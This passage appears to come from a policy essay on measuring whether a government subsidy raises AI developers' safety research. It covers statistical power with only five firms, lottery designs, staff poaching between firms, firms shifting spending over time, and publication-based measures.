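The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its first round (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). Economists could compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost to estimate the grants' effect, as Howell did for energy grants. A subsidy for frontier developers might have only five recipients and no comparison group.

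With so few firms, ordinary fluctuations can hide the effect. Suppose a developer's safety spending typically differs from its trend by 20% in any year, because it bought a large block of computing or failed to fill some posts. If these fluctuations are independent, the average across five developers will typically differ from its trend by about 9%, which is as large as the effect of a 25% match at an elasticity of 0.3. An elasticity of 1 would produce an effect of 33%, which would be much easier to see.

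The agency should therefore start collecting data at least two years before the first payment. It needs each developer's safety spending by category, the computing hours and staff behind it, and the same figures for capability research. It should also ask for each company's budget plans for the next few years before the company knows its subsidy rate. If spending later matches the plan exactly, the subsidy probably changed little. Auditors should check these plans against the versions the companies' boards approved.

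Universities and independent laboratories should report their staff numbers too. Suppose a subsidised developer hires 20 safety researchers, half of them from an unsubsidised rival. The gap between the two companies' safety staff grows by 30, but their combined safety staff grows by only 10. Using the gap alone to evaluate the subsidy would give three times the real increase.

A lottery would provide better evidence than comparing the years before and after the launch. If the agency draws two of five developers to receive a higher rate, there are only ten possible draws, so the chosen two would show the largest spending increases by chance one time in ten. If the lottery instead decides the order in which the five developers join, there are 120 possible orders. Chance would then be a much less plausible explanation if each developer's spending jumped just after its own start date.

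With a staggered start and six months between entries, the last developer waits two years and has a reason to postpone research until its turn. It may also object that the government is helping its rivals first. The agency could limit the postponement by settling the start dates quickly and calculating the baseline from spending in years before the announcement.

Varying the rate over time would avoid favouring one company, but firms could move research to the periods when the rate is high. A developer that normally spends $50 million every six months might spend $40 million when the rate is low and $60 million when it is high. Its spending would look 50% higher under the higher rate, although it had done no extra research overall.

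The agency could also hold the lottery among projects. Suppose the developers submit 100 eligible projects and half of them, chosen at random, receive a higher share. If 80% of those go ahead, compared with 60% of the rest, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18. This is enough to suggest the higher share affects which projects companies choose. The agency still wouldn't know whether total safety research rose, because a company might pay for the favoured projects by cancelling others.

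The agency also needs measures other than spending. It could repeat Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers by topic before and after the launch, to see whether neglected areas such as power-seeking receive more attention. A credit that requires publication would raise the count even if companies only released work they used to keep private, so reviewers could judge a sample of published and unpublished results without knowing which received a subsidy. The agency could also record how many other developers adopt a finding, which is closer to the spillover that justifies the payment.

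Delaney and colleagues advise funders to back some exploratory projects that will probably fail but would matter greatly if they worked. If each of 20 such projects has a 5% chance of a breakthrough, there is a 36% chance that none of them succeeds. A legislature that cancelled the programme after one round without a breakthrough would therefore often be cancelling a good programme.

Even a perfect lottery for the subsidy could not show whether it prevented a catastrophe. If the subsidy cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 90% to 95%, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence of whether the subsidy worked. An evaluation also could not show how the whole industry would have developed without the subsidy, because subsidizing one developer changes how fast its rivals develop AI, and there is no second AI industry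 for comparison.
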